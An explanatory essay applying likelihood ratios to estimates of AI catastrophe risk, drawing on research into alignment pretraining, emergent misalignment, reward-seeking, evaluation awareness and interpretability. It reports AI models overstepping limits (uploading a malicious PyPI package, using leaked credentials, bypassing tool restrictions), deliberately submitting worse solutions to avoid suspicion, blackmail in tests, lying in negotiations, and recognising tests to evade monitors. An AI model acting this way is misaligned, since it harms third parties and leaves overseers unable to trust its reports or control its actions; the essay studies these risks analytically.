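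| Later training selects a character | An AI whose goals owe nothing to characters in text | Fairly high, since the text contains bad characters too |
| A decent character is easier to reach | An AI trained only on games | Lower, provided that the character survives later training |

The comparison with games was reasonable ten years ago. Neural networks have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human examples, and advanced AI might have come from more training of that kind. Suppose that in 2016 someone thought the two routes equally likely, and gave a 70% chance of a good outcome if AI came from text and 40% if it came from games. The odds of a good outcome are then 3.5 times as high on the text route. But learning that developers had taken that route would have raised this person's overall estimate only from 55% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by 1.9. Anyone making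 an estimate in 2026 has probably already taken into account that developers trained AI on text.

### Understanding values and acting on them

A model can understand what people value without acting on it. For someone who always expected capable AI to understand people, evidence that it does has a likelihood ratio near 1. They might have given AI a 99% chance of understanding people if the outcome will be good and a 98% chance if it will be bad, a ratio of 1.01 to 1. Someone who feared that a literal-minded AI would cause a catastrophe by misreading its instructions has learned more. If they had put those chances at 99% and 50%, the ratio is about 2 to 1.

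AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which AI turns against its developers, shows how a pessimist can accept that pretraining teaches a model human concepts. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, the pretrained model understands these concepts fairly well, and the company then succeeds in training it to act as a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. The trouble starts after that. Still, the timing might matter to someone who expected AI to grasp human values only once it was too powerful to correct. That person has learned that AI grasps them earlier, while developers can still make use of that understanding.

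Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, produced a clear case of a model understanding something without acting on it. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about AI dispatchers who assign work to trading crews, following a charter of fairness rules and ignoring price. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 8,192 decisions in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

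They repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that put price above the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the rules and stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before. The same share of contrary examples also weakened bad motives, cutting profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46% in a model that had learned about profit-seeking dispatchers.

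*Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment* describes a similar gap. The researchers trained models with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) using text based on the constitution Anthropic wrote to set out how its Claude models should behave. The text improved the models' default behaviour, but the advantage did not last under pressure or conflict. The setting was simple, and the researchers ran most versions only once.

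Understanding and behaviour are somewhat connected. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic models on documents about the same constitution, then gave them a fictional test in which an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

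### How later training selects a character

According to Marks and colleagues, a pretrained model can simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Rewarding a response makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. This would explain some odd results. For example, after researchers trained a model to use outdated bird names, it began answering other questions as if it were in the 19th century, even saying that the United States had 38 states.

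The characters a model can learn from human text include bad ones. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged that goal.

One commenter on LessWrong objected that most of this evidence would have seemed to fit the theory whatever the results. Models trained to write insecure code often become malicious in general, which is supposed to show that training selects a malicious character. But most people who write insecure code are careless and well-meaning, so the commenter argued that a model that stayed friendly would also have seemed to support the theory. If each result is as probable under the theory as under its rivals,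 the likelihood ratio is 1. One of the essay's authors replied that the training examples looked malicious rather than careless, and that a friendly model would not have counted in the theory's favour. The commenter still disagreed about the code but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

Even conclusive evidence for character selection might shift the odds of a good outcome only slightly. Suppose someone thinks the theory is true in 80% of the cases that end well and 60% of those that end in catastrophe. Becoming certain of the theory would then multiply their odds of a good outcome by 80/60, or about 1.33. Evidence that bears on the outcome only through this theory can't raise the odds by more than that. A finding with a 50% probability if the theory is true and 5% if it is false would multiply them by about 1.28.

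### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. After they trained models to slip security flaws into programs, the models also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. This makes sense if training selects characters, because someone who writes insecure code for a class need not be malicious.

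*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern in the model's internal activity that exists before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed this pattern throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misbehaviour fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that had received no bad training, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. So the misbehaviour depended on a pattern the model had already learned from human text during pretraining.

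The effects of good training can spread in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it gives users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas. In tests where the AI itself had a chance to blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone, its misbehaviour rate fell from 22% to about 1%, although none of the training conversations put the AI in that position.

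For an overall estimate, emergent misalignment has a ratio close to 1. Emergent misalignment means that developers can shape a model's whole character with fairly little data, but can also spoil it by accident. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an example of such an accident from earlier work, in which broad misalignment arose when models learned to cheat at tasks in a company's real training environments. It also describes models whose misalignment didn't show up in general tests after further harmless training, but reappeared with prompts that resembled the original bad examples. If that is common, a clean result on general tests is weaker evidence of a good character than it seems.

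### Changing what the text says about AI

To measure the effect of the text, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which described AIs behaving well in one model's training text and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. Some scenarios had matching invented documents, but those drawn from a textbook did not.

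| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

After all four models had the same assistant training, they were tested with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model with good stories made misaligned choices 9% of the time on the matched scenarios, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text. That divides the odds of a misaligned choice by about five, but nobody knows how to convert this ratio for test answers into a ratio for catastrophe. The added stories also didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment.

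All four models learned from human text, so the experiment's baseline is also human text, and it doesn't measure the advantage of text over games. Ordinary text did worse than text with most of the discussion of AI removed. Human writing about AI therefore seems to shift the odds in the wrong direction, although developers can counteract this with little effort.

Researchers disagree about whether training on values needs to start early in pretraining. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good stories only in the last 1% of pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of text, inserting short first-person moral reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents. On unfamiliar moral dilemmas, inserting them from the start beat inserting them only near the end by about 4 percentage points in a small model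 and 19 points in a larger one trained on five times as much text. If the gap kept growing with scale, small experiments would understate what early training can do, but the larger model had only 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

### Training that rewards results

The main reason to expect the benefit to fade is that human text accounts for a shrinking share of training. Developers increasingly give models long tasks, such as writing a large program, and reward them for the result. That reward does not depend on whether the model resembles a person. Minder and colleagues write that AI companies already use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

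Some tasks may reward bad behaviour directly. Marks and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise profit in a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Training that rewarded the profit would also reinforce those tactics, unless developers detected and penalised them. In AI 2027, training of this kind gradually distorts the honest chatbot. It comes to count convenient phrasing as honest, and useful habits such as gathering resources become goals in themselves.

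As models become more capable, the characters in human text may also become a poorer guide. No one has yet written a true account of how a well-meaning superhuman AI behaves, so a model has to extrapolate. A more capable model would be better at playing a character who hides bad intentions, too.

Optimists reply that training tends to reuse what is already there. Marks and colleagues compare this with evolution, which made wings and flippers from the same forelimb bones. A model that can already simulate people who pursue goals has little need to develop a separate, alien way of pursuing them. Marks and colleagues add that the Assistant's character did not seem to become a worse guide to their models' behaviour during 2025, when companies greatly expanded this later training. That is an impression rather than a measurement, and they think the character could become a much worse guide in future.

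Another reply is that a pass or a fail provides at most one bit of information, so it might take an enormous number of tasks to replace a character built from trillions of words. But replacing the whole character may not be necessary. In the dispatcher experiment, 164 worked examples were enough to reverse the model's choices, although each carried more information than a pass or a fail.

The direct evidence on whether the effects of early training last is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the invented documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One version was trained on the good stories, one on the bad stories and one on neither. All three then had reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar problems, but no safety training. The versions still differed in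 the expected order on questions like those in the original study, though by less. On more realistic tests of conversation, the versions trained on good and bad stories did not differ consistently, and on tests of the model as an agent, all three had about the same average score.

Kutasov and colleagues got a more encouraging result. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate in their test from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The most likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers, but the documents also differed, so this isn't certain. Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that models revert to what they learned in pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation.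 Better text would help most in those situations.

Baines and colleagues compared two kinds of later training. Training on documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34% when the model then learned from worked examples, but by only 8% when it then learned by reinforcement without writing out its reasoning. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but then chose the cheaper crew.

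Ordinary further training seems less damaging. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that more fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining is much more robust. When Minder and colleagues trained their models further on chemistry, all of them became less aligned, but those taught values early stayed more aligned than the rest. Mixing in some of the original safety data, equal to 5% of the chemistry examples, restored most of the lost alignment. Minder and colleagues did not test whether the values survive reinforcement learning, the case that matters most.

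### A worked range

The ratios below are illustrative, not measured. They apply to someone whose estimate does not yet account for training on human text. The evidence is that models trained on human text mostly behave decently today, and that better text can improve their behaviour. Human feedback also contributes to that behaviour, so anyone who counts all of the good behaviour as evidence here should not count it again when considering feedback.

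| | Low ratio | High ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Training on results will largely decide the character of the most powerful systems | The character learned from text will mostly last, and developers will keep reinforcing it |
| Chance of the evidence if the outcome will be good | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of the evidence if misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe | 75% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio for a good outcome | 1.2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
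| A starting risk of 10% becomes | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| A starting risk of 80% becomes | 77% | 57% |

The low ratio fits OpenAI's result and the reinforcement learning results in the dispatcher experiment. The high ratio relies on Anthropic's result and assumes that the gains from early values keep growing with scale. For the ratio to fall below 1, decent behaviour would have to be more likely before a catastrophe than otherwise, perhaps because such behaviour makes developers careless. That is possible, but none of these experiments tested it.

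Both ratios apply only if all the risk comes from misaligned AI. An AI's good character does less to prevent catastrophes that people cause by misusing it. If a quarter of the starting risk comes from misuse, and the evidence is as probable before a misuse catastrophe as before a good outcome, the high ratio falls from 3 to 2. A starting risk of 10% then becomes 5.3%, and one of 80% becomes 67%.

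Someone whose pre-2025 estimate already accounted for training on human text should count only what the newer experiments add. Some of those experiments found that the benefit lasts through later training and others found that it mostly disappears, so a ratio close to 1 seems right for that person.

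## How much do human feedback and interpretability shift the odds?

In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model gets more reward for answers that the second model scores highly. Developers now add other sources of reward, such as automated checks and AI judges that apply written rules. Researchers call whatever produces the score the grader.

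Models trained with human feedback mostly behave well. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its new Claude Mythos 5 behaved about as well in tests as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Claude Mythos Preview, and better than all of Anthropic's other earlier models. Optimists take results like these as evidence that feedback gives models good aims. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a model with bad aims would misbehave in tests, since it too would have a reason to give answers that people reward.

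### Passing and failing a test

Suppose an aligned model passes a safety test 95% of the time, and a misaligned model that acts to appear aligned passes 80% of the time. Someone then runs the test on a new model that they think is equally likely to be either kind.

| Result | Chance if aligned | Chance if misaligned | Likelihood ratio | Chance of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 for aligned | 46% |
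| Fail | 5% | 20% | 4 to 1 for misaligned | 80% |

A pass is only weak evidence of alignment because both aligned and misaligned models usually pass, but a failure is strong evidence of misalignment because aligned models hardly ever fail, even though misaligned ones don't fail often. The tester considers a pass seven times as likely as a failure, so when weighted by likelihood, the small drop in the probability of misalignment after a pass balances the large rise after a failure.

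If the results were independent, twenty passes would favour an aligned model by 31 to 1 and lower the chance of misalignment to 3%. But developers often run many similar tests on the same model. Perhaps four in five misaligned models can spot this kind of test and always pass it, while the rest never notice and always fail. If aligned models are just as consistent, with 19 in 20 always passing, the first pass rules out the misaligned models that can't spot the test and the next nineteen provide no more evidence, so the chance of misalignment stays at 46%.

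A perfect record on twenty tests could even be evidence of misalignment. If aligned models make honest mistakes at random on 5% of tests, only 36% of them would pass all twenty, compared with 80% of misaligned models. Twenty passes would then raise the chance of misalignment from 50% to 69%.

Mythos 5 shows how little good test results can rule out. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that during a cybersecurity exercise the model had reached the real internet and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In its September assessment of this and three other incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

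### Pleasing the grader

A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader rewards. Researchers call the second approach reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that sees it could cheat on a programming task by writing in the expected answers, but solves the task properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating. A test of the result alone can't distinguish this model from one that never thought of cheating.

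In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve abilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing its task.

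| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The researchers also tested choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. These choices have no right answer, so a model that changes its habits is probably following someone's preference. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between users and leadership instead, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

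The study distinguishes models that follow their developers from models that follow their grader, and it is fairly strong evidence that this training run moved o3 towards following the grader. It does not distinguish a model that wants high scores for their own sake from one that wants them as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The second kind is more worrying because it has no reason to keep behaving well once graders can no longer affect what it cares about. The study also can't establish how a released model with safety training would behave.

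*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it does little to undermine the o3 result, but it is evidence against the view that any reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

### Why traits spread

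Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues (December 2026), presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A trait can spread even if the grader never checks for it, as long as attempts with the trait tend to score higher.

In a simplified version, 10% of a model's attempts involve thinking about the grader. These succeed 60% of the time and other attempts 50% of the time, and training makes each kind more common in proportion to its success rate. Each round of training therefore multiplies the odds that an attempt involves thinking about the grader by 60/50, or 1.2. The share of such attempts grows from 10% to 12% after one round and to 81% after twenty. This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, with success rates in place of the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis.

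*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with a toy system in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that had no effect on reward became more common when the researchers correlated it positively with quality, and less common when they correlated it negatively. A trait can't spread if no attempt displays it, however useful it would be.

The mathematics applies equally to good and bad traits. Honesty spreads wherever honest attempts score higher, so an optimist and a pessimist can both accept the framework and disagree about which traits actual training rewards. But one of its predictions favours the pessimist. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because thinking about the grader helps in every environment, while a habit suited to one environment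 helps only there. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, also suggests that varied training has this effect. This is awkward for developers, because varied training is the standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal.

### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described less dramatic failures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the actions had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

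These actions are more probable from a reckless model than from a well-behaved one. They do little to distinguish a well-behaved model from a patient deceiver, since a deceiver would also avoid attracting attention over a web form. The invented numbers below show the effect on someone who considers all three possibilities.

| Kind of model | Probability before | Chance of such actions turning up | Probability after |
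|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Reckless in pursuit of its task | 30% | 80% | 63% |
| Patient deceiver | 10% | 20% | 5% |

The chance that the model is misaligned in some way rises from 40% to 68%, but the chance that it is a patient deceiver halves. So whether the news should raise someone's P(doom) depends on which kind of misalignment they think would cause a catastrophe.

The more serious incidents also favour recklessness over deception, though only moderately. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that its models had kept pursuing their tasks despite the risk of harm, and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, but a competent deceiver would try to hide both.

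How common this behaviour seems depends on which runs are examined. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents at that level of severity. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran these tests and had asked the model to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Neither figure is the probability that something goes wrong in ordinary use.

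### Models that recognise tests

A misaligned model that can tell when it is being tested will pass more often. Suppose it behaves as well as an aligned model when it recognises a test, but passes only half of the tests it mistakes for real work. The 80% pass rate used earlier then corresponds to recognising two thirds of tests. Here are the results for someone who starts at 50%.

| Share of tests the misaligned model recognises | Its pass rate | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a failure |
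|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 34% | 91% |
| Two thirds | 80% | 46% | 80% |
| 95% | 93% | 49% | 59% |

As a misaligned model gets better at recognizing tests, passing them provides almost no evidence of alignment. Failing them also becomes weaker evidence of misalignment, because a larger share of the model's few failures are mistakes that an aligned model also makes.

Models recognise some tests. Højmark and colleagues found that when a prompt openly put the grader in conflict with users, some models called it a trap and sided with the users because they expected the evaluator to want that. The researchers therefore taught models about the grader through training documents instead. They also cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model obtained a task's correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic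 wrote that Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessor on most measures of alignment but gave "concerning hints" of awareness that it was being evaluated.

The same problem affects tests of whether Anthropic has fixed the behaviour behind the PyPI incident. In a simulated version of one such exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This behaviour could come from a model that would stop if the target were real or from one that produces whatever justification lets it continue.

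Anthropic did more to separate these possibilities for Mythos 5. It restarted the model partway through the original incident, after editing the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model that had made an honest mistake would probably have stopped sooner.

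### Better aligned and more dangerous

In the system card published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned so far on essentially every measure, but said it also probably posed the "greatest alignment-related risk" of any model the company had released. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes both claims, which seem to conflict. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic explained that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than earlier models, including at working around restrictions, and that people gave it more autonomy.

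The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the system card's analogy of a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice by taking them on harder climbs. The two models might compare as follows, using invented numbers.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless actions per million tasks | 10 | 5 |
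| Number of tasks | 10 million | 40 million |
| Total reckless actions | 100 | 200 |
| Chance that each one causes a disaster | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Chance of at least one disaster | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The newer model is half as likely to cause a disaster on each task, but its overall risk is more than nine times as high. Better alignment still helped, since the newer model would have had an 18% chance of causing a disaster if its risk per task had matched the older model's. "Alignment training cut the risk by almost half" and "the risk rose ninefold" would both be true, because the first is relative to that 18% and the second is relative to the older model's overall risk.

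An estimate can also rise because people trust their evidence less. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, where the company had previously rated it very low. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, although Mythos 5.1 had done better than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise. These ratings are absolute claims, but they cover one company's models, don't translate readily into percentages, and are not estimates of P(doom).

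Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains the new rating. One of its main claims is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training and tests of the models themselves. It describes such misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds, so they must be at least partly independent to justify "very unlikely" together. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would probably weaken the evidence from both the tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones.

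### What interpretability detects and misses

Interpretability might distinguish models that behave identically. A common tool is the probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity, for example to separate deceptive answers from honest ones. In February 2025, researchers at Apollo Research reported that their probes caught between 95% and 99% of a model's deceptive responses in several tests, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary responses. The researchers called the approach promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

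If those rates held for deciding whether a whole model is deceptive, a clean result would be far better evidence than passing an ordinary test. An honest model would get a clean result 99% of the time and a deceptive one 5% of the time, a ratio of about 20 to 1. Someone who began with a 50% probability that the model was deceptive would end at about 5%. But the researchers measured those rates on kinds of deception they already knew about. If the probe missed half the cases of an unfamiliar kind, the ratio would be only about 2 to 1, and the same person would end at 34%.

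False alarms are a problem when deception is rare. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a detector is 100 times as likely to flag a deceptive response as an honest one. Then only about 1 flagged response in 100 is deceptive, and somebody has to check the other 99.

An auditing exercise at Anthropic in March 2025 was closer to the real task. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so interpretability explains only part of their success. They also knew there might be something to find, and the model was much less capable than today's.

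By 2026 developers were using such methods on their leading models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Probes of Claude Fable 5's internal activity could detect whether a training environment was easy to cheat in. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, which is good evidence that the representation affects behaviour.

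The 5% includes only the episodes the monitor detected, and nobody knows how many it missed. Interpretability contributed rather little in the most important recent case. Anthropic wrote that its analyses of Mythos 5 "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state did. Rerunning the incident with edited evidence was more informative.

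Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also miss incidents. Anthropic found that its new monitors of this kind, which review transcripts afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. They caught the other incidents, and a separate system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in the PyPI incident.

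Interpretability researchers are often cautious about how much assurance their work can give. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. Detecting a problem also doesn't fix it. If developers train a model until a detector stops flagging deception, they may get an honest model or one whose deception the detector misses.

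### How much of the risk a tool can reduce

"Interpretability reduces the risk" is a causal claim, and it applies only to some routes to catastrophe. A tool that reveals hidden aims does little to stop people from misusing an obedient model or competition from gradually reducing human control. It also doesn't help if a company knows about a problem and releases the model anyway.

Suppose undetected misalignment contributes 10 percentage points of risk and all other routes contribute 5. A tool that halves the first lowers the total from 15% to 10%, a cut of one third. In general, the proportional cut is the fraction of the total risk that the tool can affect (here 2/3) multiplied by the fraction of that risk it removes (here 1/2). A tool that eliminated the risk from undetected misalignment would still leave the 5% from other routes.

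| Risk from undetected misalignment | Risk from other routes | Total with a tool that halves the former | Total with a tool that removes 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 10% | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 14% | 14.5% | 14.1% |

All three rows start from a P(doom) of 15%, but the better tool cuts it by three fifths in the top row and by less than a tenth in the bottom one. People with the same P(doom) can therefore disagree about whether interpretability deserves more money, even if they agree about how well it works.

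Adding up the routes like this is slightly too optimistic, because a world that escapes misalignment can still suffer one of the other catastrophes. In the first example, accounting for this would raise the total from 10% to about 10.3%. The total may need a larger correction if the tool changes how people behave. If reassuring results led companies to release powerful models sooner, and this raised the risk through other routes from 5% to 8%, the total would fall only to 13%.

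### Learning from small failures

Developers have made many mistakes with AI models and corrected them. This record supports optimism better than good test scores do, because it is evidence about how the whole process will go. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects progress to stay gradual enough that no single new model gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, likewise says developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

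Some people have changed their estimates a lot. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Between the midpoints of these ranges, the odds fell by a factor of about 12. He thinks current models are more aligned than he expected, and he is hopeful about using trusted but weaker models to monitor stronger ones.

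The incidents themselves provide some evidence of correction. The fall from 80% to 30% in the simulated exercise cuts the odds of a severely harmful action by a factor of about nine, although the newer models may have behaved differently because they recognised the simulation. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But new problems keep appearing. In July 2026 Anthropic noted substantial progress on its old tests for blackmail, but described four further kinds of failure in new scenarios, with examples such as altering records and hiding a code change.

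How much a record of corrections should change someone's estimate depends on which possibilities they consider. Suppose developers have found and fixed ten failures before any did serious harm. A reliable process has a 95% chance of handling each failure, and an unreliable one has a 70% chance. A third possibility is that the process is as reliable as the first for now but will stop working once AI can hide its failures or cause irreversible damage.

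| Nature of the process | Probability before | Chance of ten corrections | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, and will remain so | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| Already unreliable | 25% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Reliable only while failures are noticeable and recoverable | 25% | 60% | 33% |

The ten corrections favour a reliable process over an unreliable one by about 21 to 1. But they don't distinguish a process that will remain reliable from one that will stop working later, since both would have produced the same record so far. The optimists' argument therefore depends on future failures remaining noticeable and recoverable. Someone who is confident of that can find the past corrections very reassuring.

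Leike himself says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many methods to start breaking down once models are far beyond human ability. A misaligned model that helped design its successor could pass on its aims without causing any visible failure for people to correct. Optimists reply that each new model will be only slightly more capable than the last, so people and older models could keep checking it.

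So far the failures have been recoverable, but developers have sometimes been slow to notice them. One of the four cybersecurity incidents took place in January 2026. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August while gathering material for an outside investigation.

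## Where do optimists and pessimists confuse the two kinds of claim?

Few published arguments about AI risk give likelihood ratios. Most give reasons for hope or fear and then a verdict, and the reader has to find the step that connects the reasons to the verdict. In the best-known cases, the author supplied that step but argued for it much less than for everything else. Critics have sometimes attacked an absolute claim that the author never made.

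### "AI is easy to control"

In late 2023 the machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published "AI is easy to control", an essay that put the risk at 1%. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) takes this to be the chance that AI ever causes human extinction or something close to it. The table gives the main premises, drawn from quotations in his reply and in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (Samin, 2023), and from later comments on the essay.

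| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Developers can read and adjust every connection in an AI, which nobody can do to a brain | Compares AI with people |
| Developers control everything an AI sees, and can reset it and repeat an experiment | Compares AI with people |
| Research on controlling AI is easier than research on controlling people | Compares AI with people |
| Training makes an AI with a secret murder plot less likely to carry it out | Compares AI before and after training |
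| AI will learn human values before it is capable enough to destroy civilisation | Describes what will happen |
| Each generation of controllable AI can help control the next | Describes what will happen |

The comparisons with people could not produce the 1% figure by themselves, because people are not a very safe baseline. Belrose and Pope call human alignment "highly imperfect" and note that many people are selfish when they can get away with it. If half of all people would abuse absolute power, and an AI's odds of behaving well were ten times as high as a person's, the AI would have about a 9% chance of abusing it. If only 5% of people would abuse it, the AI's chance would be about 0.5%, using the same factor of ten.

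The rest of the argument depends mostly on the last premise in the table. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Ryan Greenblatt quotes Belrose and Pope as writing that this process looks able to "continue indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability". The remaining risk depends on the chance that control fails in each generation, given that it held in the earlier ones.

| Chance of failure in the first generation | Chance in later generations | Chance of failure within ten generations |
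|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Stays the same | 1% |
| 1% | Stays the same | 10% |
| 1% | Halves each time | 2% |
| 0.1% | Doubles each time | 72% |

If better AI makes control easier, the total risk stays low even over hundreds of generations. If each generation is harder to check than the last, an excellent start does not help for long. Greenblatt thinks the argument works if each generation can make sure that the next is really aligned. It may not work if each can only prevent the next from causing a catastrophe while getting useful work out of it. For example, every AI smarter than people might be deceptive and wait to act until its tasks become too hard for people to check.

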